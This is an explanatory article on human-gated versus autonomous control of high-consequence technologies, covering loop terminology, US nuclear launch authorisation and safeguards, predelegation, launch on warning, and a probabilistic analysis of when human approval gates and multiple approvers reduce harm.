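# Human-gated and autonomous control of high-consequence technologies

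## Human-gated and autonomous control: what the terms mean

Human-gated control and autonomous control are two ways of running a technology that can do great harm. Under human-gated control, the system cannot take a consequential step until a person approves it. Under autonomous control, once someone has activated the system, it takes consequential steps without waiting for approval. The use of nuclear weapons is the main example of human-gated control. Automated air defences are a long-standing example of autonomous control, and AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, are a recent one.

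A crew on duty with land-based nuclear missiles cannot launch them on its own judgement. Even if the officers feel certain that an attack is under way, they must wait for a valid order, which in the United States only the president can give. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can fire without waiting for its operators' approval. Its radar detects an object, its software compares the object's speed and course with stored criteria for an attacking missile, and the battery fires if they match. The operators can watch and, if they are quick enough, stop it.

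The missile crew is waiting at a gate, a point where a process stops until a named person or group allows it to continue. An alarm or an on-screen notice is not a gate if the process continues regardless. The battery has only one gate, when an officer switches it to automatic. The same launcher can therefore be human-gated or autonomous depending on a switch, or sometimes only on a rule. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how forces use them. In those cases the gate is a rule, which a commander under pressure can set aside more easily than a lock.

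### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation usually classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to the machine's control loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Official US definitions date from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a policy directive better known as Directive 3000.09. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out a similar scheme that applies to any machine, not only weapons.

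| Position of the human | Scharre | Department of Defense, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: a person must approve each action | Semi-autonomous operation: the machine performs a task, then "stops and waits for approval from the human operator before continuing" | Semi-autonomous weapon system: "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected |
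| On the loop: a person can stop an action but need not approve it | Supervised autonomous operation: the machine "will continue performing the task unless the human operator intervenes" | Human-supervised autonomous weapon system: operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs |
| Out of the loop: a person can do neither in time | Fully autonomous operation: the operator "does not have the ability to supervise its operation and intervene" | Autonomous weapon system: after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from a human operator |

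The two sets of categories do not match exactly. Scharre classifies a system by whether the machine halts, while the Department classifies it by who picked the target. The Department's last category also includes the one above it, so under American policy a human on the loop is supervising an autonomous weapon.

The loop phrases are not official terms. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that "human in the loop" never appears in the Department's policy and that the directive does not require a human in the loop. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) mistakenly credits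 the Department with a 2012 definition containing the words "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", which do not appear in the directive.

The official wording has changed little since. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it also defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive again. It also requires that AI for national security be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". This is an on-the-loop standard, so a system could meet it with no human gate after activation.

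Human control then depends largely on whether the person can intervene in time. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where giving the person inside a steering wheel creates "merely the illusion of control", particularly if that person is not paying attention. An operator who has only half a second to press a stop button is out of the loop, even if the designers intended otherwise.

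### The scope of an authorisation

Barring malfunction, a human decision lies behind every machine action, even when the human is described as "out of the loop". Somebody buried the mine, switched on the battery or typed the instruction. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a person authorised than whether anyone did. The scope of an authorisation is the number of later actions that can follow from one human approval, together with the area and period in which they can occur.

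A soldier who lays a landmine authorises one explosion at a chosen place but leaves the time open. The mine may go off that night under an enemy patrol or twenty years later under a farmer. It is among the simplest of weapons, yet it explodes without further human approval. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to cover mundane systems that have existed for decades. The Pentagon explicitly exempts mines from its directive on autonomous weapons.

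Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM, a fast American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and has little ability to search, so the operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The operator can therefore consider the particular target, including whether it is near civilians. No one can intervene after launch, but the approval covers only one strike, on one object, within minutes. For that reason, the Department of Defense counts such fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews use them so that other targets stay out of the seeker's view.

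The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operator needs only a general idea of where radars might be. Although it can strike only once, the person who launches it decides to attack radars somewhere in that area and cannot take account of the surroundings of the particular radar it finds, such as a school next door.

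Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with the same kind of sensor and several missiles. If the drone radios back each target and waits for approval, each approval is about as narrow as the launch of a HARM, even though the drone roams at least as widely as a Harpy. Without that gate, one take-off order covers every strike until the missiles run out. Launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force, because nobody can recover the weapon. But a drone can patrol before any fighting has begun, so a commander who sends out a fully autonomous one may have handed over the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice of targets.

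A household thermostat has a far larger scope than any of these weapons if we count only actions. If it is set once in October, it may switch the heating on and off thousands of times by spring. An owner who is away from the house is out of the loop, unless they check the thermostat by phone and can change it from there, which puts them on the loop. This is not alarming because the worst outcome is a cold house or a large bill. Scope measures how much one approval allows a system to do. How bad the outcome could be also depends on damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it.

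Suppose a company gives an AI agent its passwords and a week to move customer records to a new system. That one approval may lead to many thousands of actions. The "area" is every account and machine the passwords open, which may be more than anyone at the company has mapped. A mine can only explode and a Harpy can only dive at a radar, but the agent might write programs, delete files, buy storage or email a supplier. The company sets the scope, including the one-week limit, and could narrow it by issuing fewer passwords, setting an expiry date for them, or placing gates before deletions and payments.

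Human-gated systems need the same scrutiny. A person must authorize a nuclear launch, but a single valid order may release one warhead or hundreds, and no one can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

### Who informs, who decides and who carries out

The term "human control" conflates three jobs: supplying the information, making the decision and carrying it out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides any control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. People or machines can do each job, in almost any combination.

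In a typical drone strike in the war between Russia and Ukraine, people still do most of the work in all three. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, describe a team of three to six people for a single small drone. One person watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, a commander decides whether to attack, a pilot flies the drone and an engineer prepares the explosive. Software is moving into some of these jobs faster than others. Ukraine's battlefield system, Delta, already merges satellite data, drone video, acoustic sensor data and civilian reports into a shared picture. Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over target selection too, and argue that the software itself should then count as an autonomous weapon, whatever munition it directs.

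Their proposal follows the logic of the existing definition, which is based on selecting and engaging targets, regardless of hardware. It does not address the harder case of a commander who approves every strike but relies for every fact on software that has already ranked the targets. The human is in the loop under either definition in the table, but the software has done much of the work that the word "decision" implies.

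The same gap exists for nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion of AI in nuclear command has centred on warning, targeting and decision support, which mostly inform decisions. It also finds that each country has its own understanding of "human control". Some government pledges cover informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, while others cover only the decision itself.

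### False action and missed action

A false action occurs when the system acts but should not have. A missed action occurs when the system should have acted but failed to, or acted too late. Both terms apply to the whole system, including the people in it. They are close to the false positives and false negatives of nuclear warning, which Su and colleagues describe as seeing a launch or threat where none exists and missing a real strike. But a false positive is an error in the information, and it becomes a false action only if a person or machine acts on it.

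The terms are also wider than those in the Pentagon's policy, whose guidelines aim to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or things the operators did not intend to target. Scharre also defines failure as a departure from what the operator intended. By that standard, a missile has not failed if it flies as intended after a valid order based on a false alarm. Under the terms used here, the launch is still a false action, and a nuclear launch of this sort would be the worst kind.

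Safety, in comparing the two arrangements, means low expected harm from both kinds of error. Over a given period:

expected harm = (expected number of false actions × average harm of each) + (expected number of missed actions × average harm of each)

An air-defence battery that is never switched on adds nothing to the first term, because it never fires at the wrong target, but the second term includes the harm to people in the base when a missile arrives. Concern about that harm helps explain why the Department of Defense directive of 2012 allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, other than humans, to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle. For nuclear weapons, nobody has good figures for any of the four quantities. The sum is still useful there, because people on either side of the argument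 who use it must count both errors, not only the one they fear more.

### Fixed rules and chosen means

The word "autonomous" has a second meaning, which describes how sophisticated a machine is, and this causes confusion. Scharre observes that in everyday use people call simple threshold devices such as mines and old thermostats "automatic", call complex rule-following systems "automated", and sometimes reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or pursue goals. A machine's sophistication is independent of whether anyone has to approve its actions. For example, a mine needs no approval even though it is crude, and a sophisticated AI agent is human-gated if it has to get approval before running each command.

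Sophistication also matters because it can make a system's behavior harder to predict. Automation that follows fixed rules does what its programmers specified for each input, so the person who switches it on can in principle know beforehand what kinds of things it will do. An agent receives a goal and chooses how to achieve it. CSIS describes a military agent as a drone that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. In mid-2026, Bondar and Mande judged that no one had fielded a drone with all these capabilities, though Russia had come closest.

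Scharre holds that controlling a machine without real-time supervision depends on being able to predict what it will do and to correct it when it goes wrong. Someone who approves a goal also approves means they have not seen, so they are less able to predict what the machine will do. This differs only in degree from approving a set of rules, because complicated rules can surprise even the people who wrote them. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, an interaction that testing had not caught.

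A gate might have helped with some of these surprises but not others, and in air defence the delay might have killed people. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on the kind of action and the conditions.

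## How the use of a nuclear weapon is authorised

Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making* that the United States has published far more about its nuclear command system than any other nuclear state. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, command posts and radio links that connects the president to the weapons. Much about the network remains secret, and most published timings are estimates by former officers and outside analysts.

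### From warning to launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how officials would use those minutes if the president chose to fire back before the warheads landed. Blair had been a launch officer for silo-based Minuteman missiles.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Who or what performs it |
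|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and send the data to warning centres | Machines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | People, using machine data |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call in advisers | People |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | People |
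| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, computers update the predicted targets and warning teams confirm the attack | Machines and people |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | One person |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity | The president and the Pentagon war room |
| 18–20 | The war room writes and transmits the launch order | People and machines |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signals | People and machines |
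| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Machines |

The first Russian warheads would explode between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines would begin firing at about minute 35.

Two commands assess the warning: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs with Canada, and US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Their teams look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the official name for this check, "dual phenomenology". By Blair's timings, however, the radars detect the missiles only after the president's first briefing. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake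 the president. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, warns that a president under such time pressure might order a launch before any radar data arrives.

The alert begins with a conference among warning officers, and more senior people join as it grows more serious. A formal decision conference starts when the president wants to discuss nuclear options. Advisers can miss both conferences. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line.

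The options come from a book of prepared strike plans in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, so planners simplified it. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can ask for a new plan, but in a crisis Strategic Command would have time to build only a small one. Planners therefore decide the likely scope of a launch order, including the number of weapons and their targets, long before the president gives it. Most presidents were horrified when they saw the existing plans, according to CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*.

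To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. Staff in the Pentagon war room then turn the president's choice into a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.

Each missile crew has two officers. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its code with the one in the message. If the codes match, they enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew's key turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough to launch. The missiles would therefore still launch if the other three crews, six of the ten officers, refused, as Knight-Boyle notes. A submarine launch reportedly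 needs four people, including the captain. Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

Machines already provide much of the information for the decision and do much of the work of carrying it out. They detect an enemy launch, predict its targets, generate the president's daily code, aim the missiles and time the salvo. People still make every decision to proceed, but in the first ten minutes they depend on sensors and software for most of what they know about the attack.

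Estimates vary of how much of the half hour the president would have to decide. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes, while the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) cites analysts who put it at less than ten. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that the attack is real and to launch missiles in response. A submarine close to the American coast would leave even less time, because its missiles could land in about 15 minutes, which on Blair's timeline is before the president has finished deliberating.

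### The always/never dilemma

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". These two requirements conflict. If only Washington holds the code to a weapon, a rogue crew cannot fire it, but neither can a loyal crew after an attack has destroyed Washington. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls this always/never dilemma a fundamental problem for every nuclear state. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, civilian control, which can make the other two harder to meet.

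The missile crews' voting system is one compromise between the two aims. A launch takes votes from two of the squadron's five crews, so no crew can launch the missiles alone, but the squadron can still fire if an attack has killed most of its crews.

A force fails the "always" requirement by missing an action and the "never" requirement by taking a false one. But it could meet both requirements perfectly and still start a nuclear war by mistake, because a launch that the president properly orders on a false alarm violates neither.

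Most of the safeguards on the weapons serve the "never" half, and each is for a different threat.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | A coded lock prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code | A thief, or a crew acting without orders | Anyone who has the code |
| Two-person rule | Two authorised people must each check and act | One rogue officer, or one officer's mistake | Two people who conspire or make the same mistake |
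| Sealed authenticators | Crews compare a code in the order with one locked in their safe | A forged order from outside | A false order from inside a command centre |
| Separation of codes from weapons | Command centres hold the unlock codes and send them only with an order | A whole crew that decides to launch | Command-centre staff who send a false order that crews obey |

Locks may only delay unauthorised use. The Department of Defense safety manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes such measures as ones that "prevent or delay" it. Thieves might eventually get round a stolen weapon's lock, so guards and the means to recover the weapon still matter.

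When the codes in a launch order match a crew's sealed authenticators, the match shows only that the order came from a command centre. Crews assume that it came from the president, but Blair explains that the Pentagon war room and its alternates hold all the codes in the order. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

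The United States was slow to separate launch codes from weapons at sea. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders were technically able to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to the submarines' missiles. Before that, the main protection against an unauthorised launch by a crew was the number of people aboard who would have had to take part.

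### One person gives the order

All these safeguards test whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In the United States, the president has sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons and can order a first strike as well as a retaliatory one. At least two missile crews must act before a squadron's missiles launch, but nobody else has to approve the president's decision.

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, which President Harry Truman did not issue himself. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade any further atomic bombing without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948.

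Critics today worry more about the president than about the generals. The defence secretary has no veto. Wellerstein cites William Perry, who once held the post, as saying that its role is advisory and that a determined president could bypass it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

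Officers must refuse an illegal order, but people who know the system disagree about how much protection this gives. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order a strike, the officers receiving the call would ask why and bring in others. With no incoming missiles, they would have time to do so. Blair objects that the war room normally sends the order directly to the crews at the same moment as to Strategic Command, so a cancellation would almost certainly come too late.

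These accounts are compatible. The few officers who hear the president before the order goes out might be able to delay it. The missile crews who receive it can check the codes but cannot know why the president gave the order. Even the officers who hear the president would find it harder to object during a war, when an order to use nuclear weapons might not look strange. Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, thinks a launch by a president who has simply gone mad is very unlikely, but sees little protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

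The case for a single decision-maker rests on speed and deterrence. If a launch needed the consent of three people, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating one of them. That argument is weaker for a first strike, where there is usually time to consult. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defence secretary confirm that a first-use order came from the president and that the attorney general certify that it was legal. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals.

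On paper, Russia appears to spread the authority more widely than the United States does. Its doctrine gives the decision to the president, but Arceneaux reports that the procedure requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act jointly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the minister or the chief could refuse in practice.

### Predelegation

In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no dependable way to send a president's order to its forces. A surprise attack might have killed the president before any order went out. Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation.

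In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Broader instructions, based on his authorisation of May 1957, covered cases in which "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. The version he approved in 1959 allowed certain commanders to respond to major attacks with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. He wrote parts of the instructions and told his defence secretary to make sure that every commander understood them the same way. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at times between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

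John F. Kennedy kept the instructions, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned in January 1961 that an officer who had lost contact with the president might respond to a major Soviet military move by starting a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional and only one of them was responsible. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to change the orders, and he did. The new orders told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

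Feaver and Geers describe the advantages of predelegation. An enemy cannot disable the arsenal by killing the president or cutting communications, because commanders already have their orders. Those orders are lawful, since they come from the president. Finding the president's legal successor instead could take too long, and few people in the line of succession would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive.

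The main objection is that predelegation cannot work alongside the locks. A commander who may have to act when all communication with Washington is cut must already hold everything a launch requires, including the codes. That commander could therefore issue an unauthorised order that looks genuine to all subordinates. Commanders may also feel pressure to use weapons they are about to lose, whereas a civilian leader might accept the loss to keep a war from spreading. Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed air-defence missiles, which must be used within a short time and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada rather than on enemy soil.

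Presidents gradually took the authority back. The last formal predelegation appears to have ended in 1992, when NORAD's commander lost permission to use low-yield weapons in defence of American or Canadian territory. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". But Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know whether any such authority remains.

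### Launch on warning

Better sensors and communications, and missiles that could be launched within minutes, gave presidents launch on warning as another way to make retaliation certain. Under launch on warning, a state fires after its sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads arrive. The usual term for this option in American policy is "launch under attack", although Hays reserves that term for a launch after the first explosions.

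Launch on warning exists as an option because silos cannot move and an enemy knows where they are. A large attack could destroy many of the 400 or so land-based missiles, along with the command posts and perhaps the president. Predelegation dealt with this danger by giving the decision to someone lower down, whereas launch on warning leaves it with the president, who must decide sooner and with less evidence. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the missiles stayed ready for prompt launch after the Cold War.

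General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said the military had built a system that pushed the president "invariably" towards firing before the enemy's warheads landed. Officers call this "jamming" the president. According to Blair, the military still rehearses it in exercises, and in some high-threat situations Strategic Command's briefing might last only 30 seconds.

Supporters of the policy reply that nothing obliges a president to launch. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Missiles on submarines would survive, and bombers could take off early and turn back. Some analysts add that a president is unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

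The submarines are the stronger part of this reply because they remove the military need to hurry, but a president with a few minutes to decide and a briefer recommending a response would still be under pressure. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a former commander of NORAD, draws on the many exercises he watched. He thought it highly likely that a president would be uncertain during those minutes, and so might either launch on a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

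Winnefeld proposes a third choice, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation by submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, but delay it for a few hours. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the retaliation would go ahead if a real attack killed the president. In effect, the president would be in the loop when approving the strike and then on the loop, able to stop it. The plan would fail if the warning was false and the president died, or lost the means to cancel, before the deadline. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely unlikely. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt the plan, because it could weaken deterrence and allies' confidence in American protection.

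### Delegation during a crisis

Delegation can also mean handing over the physical ability to use a weapon, with or without permission to use it. Every nuclear state must do this eventually, since soldiers and sailors fire the weapons. Arceneaux therefore classifies states by when they do it. Under delegative control, operators have usable weapons even in peacetime. Under conditional control, operators get usable weapons early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late in a crisis to hand them over. Until then, they often store warheads apart from missiles and use coded locks.

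Arceneaux argues that early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines. Moving warheads and removing locks can look like preparation for an attack, which may prompt the other side to do the same. Military officers gain influence over decisions just when political leaders may be looking for a way to de-escalate. Delegation also happens when information is poor and people are most likely to misread events. He places Russia and North Korea in the conditional group. Russia has permissive action links but would probably remove them as it mobilised. China, which he places in the assertive group, would keep central control for longer.

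The argument for delegating early is that waiting can also be dangerous. A state that keeps its warheads in storage and its codes in the capital may be unable to retaliate after a surprise attack, which Arceneaux accepts as a drawback of assertive control. An enemy that knows this might be tempted to strike first. Early delegation could therefore prevent some wars while making others more likely. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody can measure either effect. Arceneaux argues from how crises tend to unfold, and the argument is most persuasive for a state whose weapons would probably survive a first strike, because that state gains little by delegating early.

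Britain, whose nuclear missiles are all on submarines, delegates the decision to launch them only if all communications are lost. Each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling the submarine captains what to do in that case. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

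## When a human gate adds safety and when it takes safety away

A person at a gate prevents harm by stopping a false action, and causes harm by blocking a necessary action or approving it too late. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to weigh such effects when deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion needs each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the likelihood of a real failure. The same reasoning gives a condition for gates. A gate lowers expected harm when

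(rate of false triggers × share the person stops × cost of a false action) > (rate of true triggers × share the person blocks or delays too long × cost of a missed action)

A trigger is any occasion on which the machine would act if no human approval were required. The trigger is true if the machine should act and false if it should not. Threats that the machine fails to detect are not triggers of either kind, because they produce no action for a person to approve.

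Suppose the software of an air-defence battery near a front line mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile twice a month (all numbers here are invented). If an operator must approve each shot, the operator catches 80% of these errors, and each one that gets through kills five people. The gate therefore saves 2 × 0.8 × 5 = 8 lives a month. In the same month the enemy fires ten real missiles. The operator is too slow for 10% of them, and each missile that lands kills 20 people, so the gate causes 10 × 0.1 × 20 = 20 deaths. The battery should therefore fire automatically. If the enemy fires only one missile a month, the gate causes two deaths and still saves eight lives, so the operator should have to approve each shot. At four missiles a month, the gate causes as many deaths as it prevents.

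The crew and software are the same in both cases, which is a good argument for letting commanders switch modes. But the commander has to know which case applies. A surprise attack arrives while the battery still requires human approval, and an airliner may stray into range after the crew has switched to automatic mode.

The share of false actions a person stops, and the share of necessary ones they block or delay, also depend on how long they have. An operator with ten minutes can ask another radar station for its data. With only ten seconds, the operator will stop fewer false actions and block or delay more of the necessary ones. The harm from a false action also depends on whether there is a gate. Scharre points out that a faulty weapon without one might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, whereas a person approving each shot has a chance to notice the error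 after the first.

For nuclear retaliation, the condition strongly favours a human gate. No state has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed one, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Acting on a false warning could kill hundreds of millions of people. The harm from failing to retaliate is harder to estimate, because retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, and its main value is deterring the attack beforehand. A gate that seemed likely to block retaliation against a real attack could weaken that deterrence and make such an attack more likely, though less so for a country whose submarines could still retaliate hours later.

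### How much a second person adds

The usual way to strengthen a gate is to require more people to agree. Suppose each person passes a false alarm with probability *q* = 0.1. If their errors are independent, two people both pass it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and three all pass it 0.1% of the time.

People who work together seldom err independently, because they may read the same faulty display or have had the same training. Engineers have the same problem with duplicate pumps and sensors, and call it common-cause failure: one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the most widely used way to calculate its effect, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failures into a share β that comes from a common cause and hits every component together, and a remainder that strikes each one separately. For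 *k* people, the chance that all of them pass a false alarm is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)^k

With β = 0.2, this gives 0.02 + 0.08² = 2.6% for two people and 0.02 + 0.08³ = 2.1% for three. The last two columns of the table show the chance that the people pass at least one serious false alarm in 30 years, assuming one occurs each year.

| People who must all approve | Chance per alarm, independent errors | Chance per alarm, β = 0.2 | Chance over 30 years, independent errors | Chance over 30 years, β = 0.2 |
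|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 26% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% | 46% |

The third person adds little because no number of people can bring the chance below βq, which is 2% here. Making the two people less alike works better. Halving β to 0.1 lowers the chance for two people to 1.8%, which is lower than any number of people could reach at β = 0.2. Rausand and Lundteigen list the features that make failures occur together, including shared design, software, procedures, staff and location. Two officers in one launch capsule who check the same message against the same procedure share most of these, and they would share fewer if one of them worked in another building with a different sensor.

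Nobody has measured β for people judging a nuclear warning. For machinery, one international safety standard gives 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a safety action, and an older checklist goes up to 30%. Analysts who study human error in nuclear power stations use a similar scale for how far one mistake raises the chance of the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the scale's three middle settings, 5%, 14.3% and 50%, have had no documented basis since a handbook introduced them more than 40 years ago. The example's β of 0.2 has about the same effect for two people as a setting of 18%. At the 50% setting, both people would pass 5.5% of false alarms.

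Yang and Park have begun to replace these assumptions with data from students operating a simulated reactor. Their first estimates range from 20% to 100%, but they come from only eight pairs of actions, with one or two double failures in each. The estimates also concern successive steps by the same person, so they are weak evidence about two people checking each other. Still, they don't support assuming that errors are independent.

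### The case for trusting the machine

Suppose a machine judges the same alarms and wrongly acts on one in 1,000. Over 30 years, the chance that it wrongly acts at least once is about 3%, compared with 55% for the two people. Anyone who wants to keep the people has to explain why the higher risk is worth taking.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that automation has improved safety in nuclear power stations and airliners. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) says that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in nuclear early warning, because it can process large amounts of data quickly. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies find that people rely on alarm systems less than they should, and that a person and a system together often tell real problems from false ones less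 well than the system alone.

A human gate can only block actions that the machine proposes. If the machine proposes a false action once in 1,000 alarms and a person then has to approve it, the combined rate of false actions cannot exceed one in 1,000 and will probably be lower. People who distrust a reliable machine do harm by blocking necessary actions. High accuracy is therefore a strong reason to have the machine screen alarms before people decide, but it justifies removing the people only where their delays or refusals would do more harm than the errors they catch. The one exception is that designers who count on a person to catch mistakes may let the machine propose actions on weaker evidence. If people then approve too readily, the combination could be worse than a cautious machine alone. There is evidence that people over-trust machines, so this is a real possibility.

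The figure of one in 1,000 also has to be true. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 3,000 independent false alarms without a mistake. If serious false alarms came once a year, collecting that many would take about 3,000 years. Simulated alarms would be quicker, but the result would hold only if real alarms resembled them. Horowitz and colleagues warn that systems following fixed rules often perform poorly in new situations, and a nuclear crisis might well be a new situation.

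An error rate measured on ordinary alarms reflects how often a machine fails by chance, so it is unreliable when an adversary is shaping the input. An enemy would search for an input that makes the machine fail and use it deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues describe attacks that fool image-recognition networks into confident mistakes, and others that corrupt the data a system learns from. People can be deceived too, but a trick that works on one officer may not work on another.

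The last requirement is that copies of the machine do not share a flaw. Ten identical systems do not provide ten independent judgments, because an input that causes an error in one will cause the same error in all of them. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the β calculation to software in digital control systems for this reason. For exact copies given the same input, β is close to 1, so a second copy adds almost no safety.

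Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that governments agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year, and use any mixture of people and software that stays below it. The idea of regulating the result comes from civil nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains it with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. To estimate the risk, analysts would start with an event such as an AI system generating false threat data. They would then multiply the chances that backup systems fail to correct it, that operators fail to check the source, and so on.

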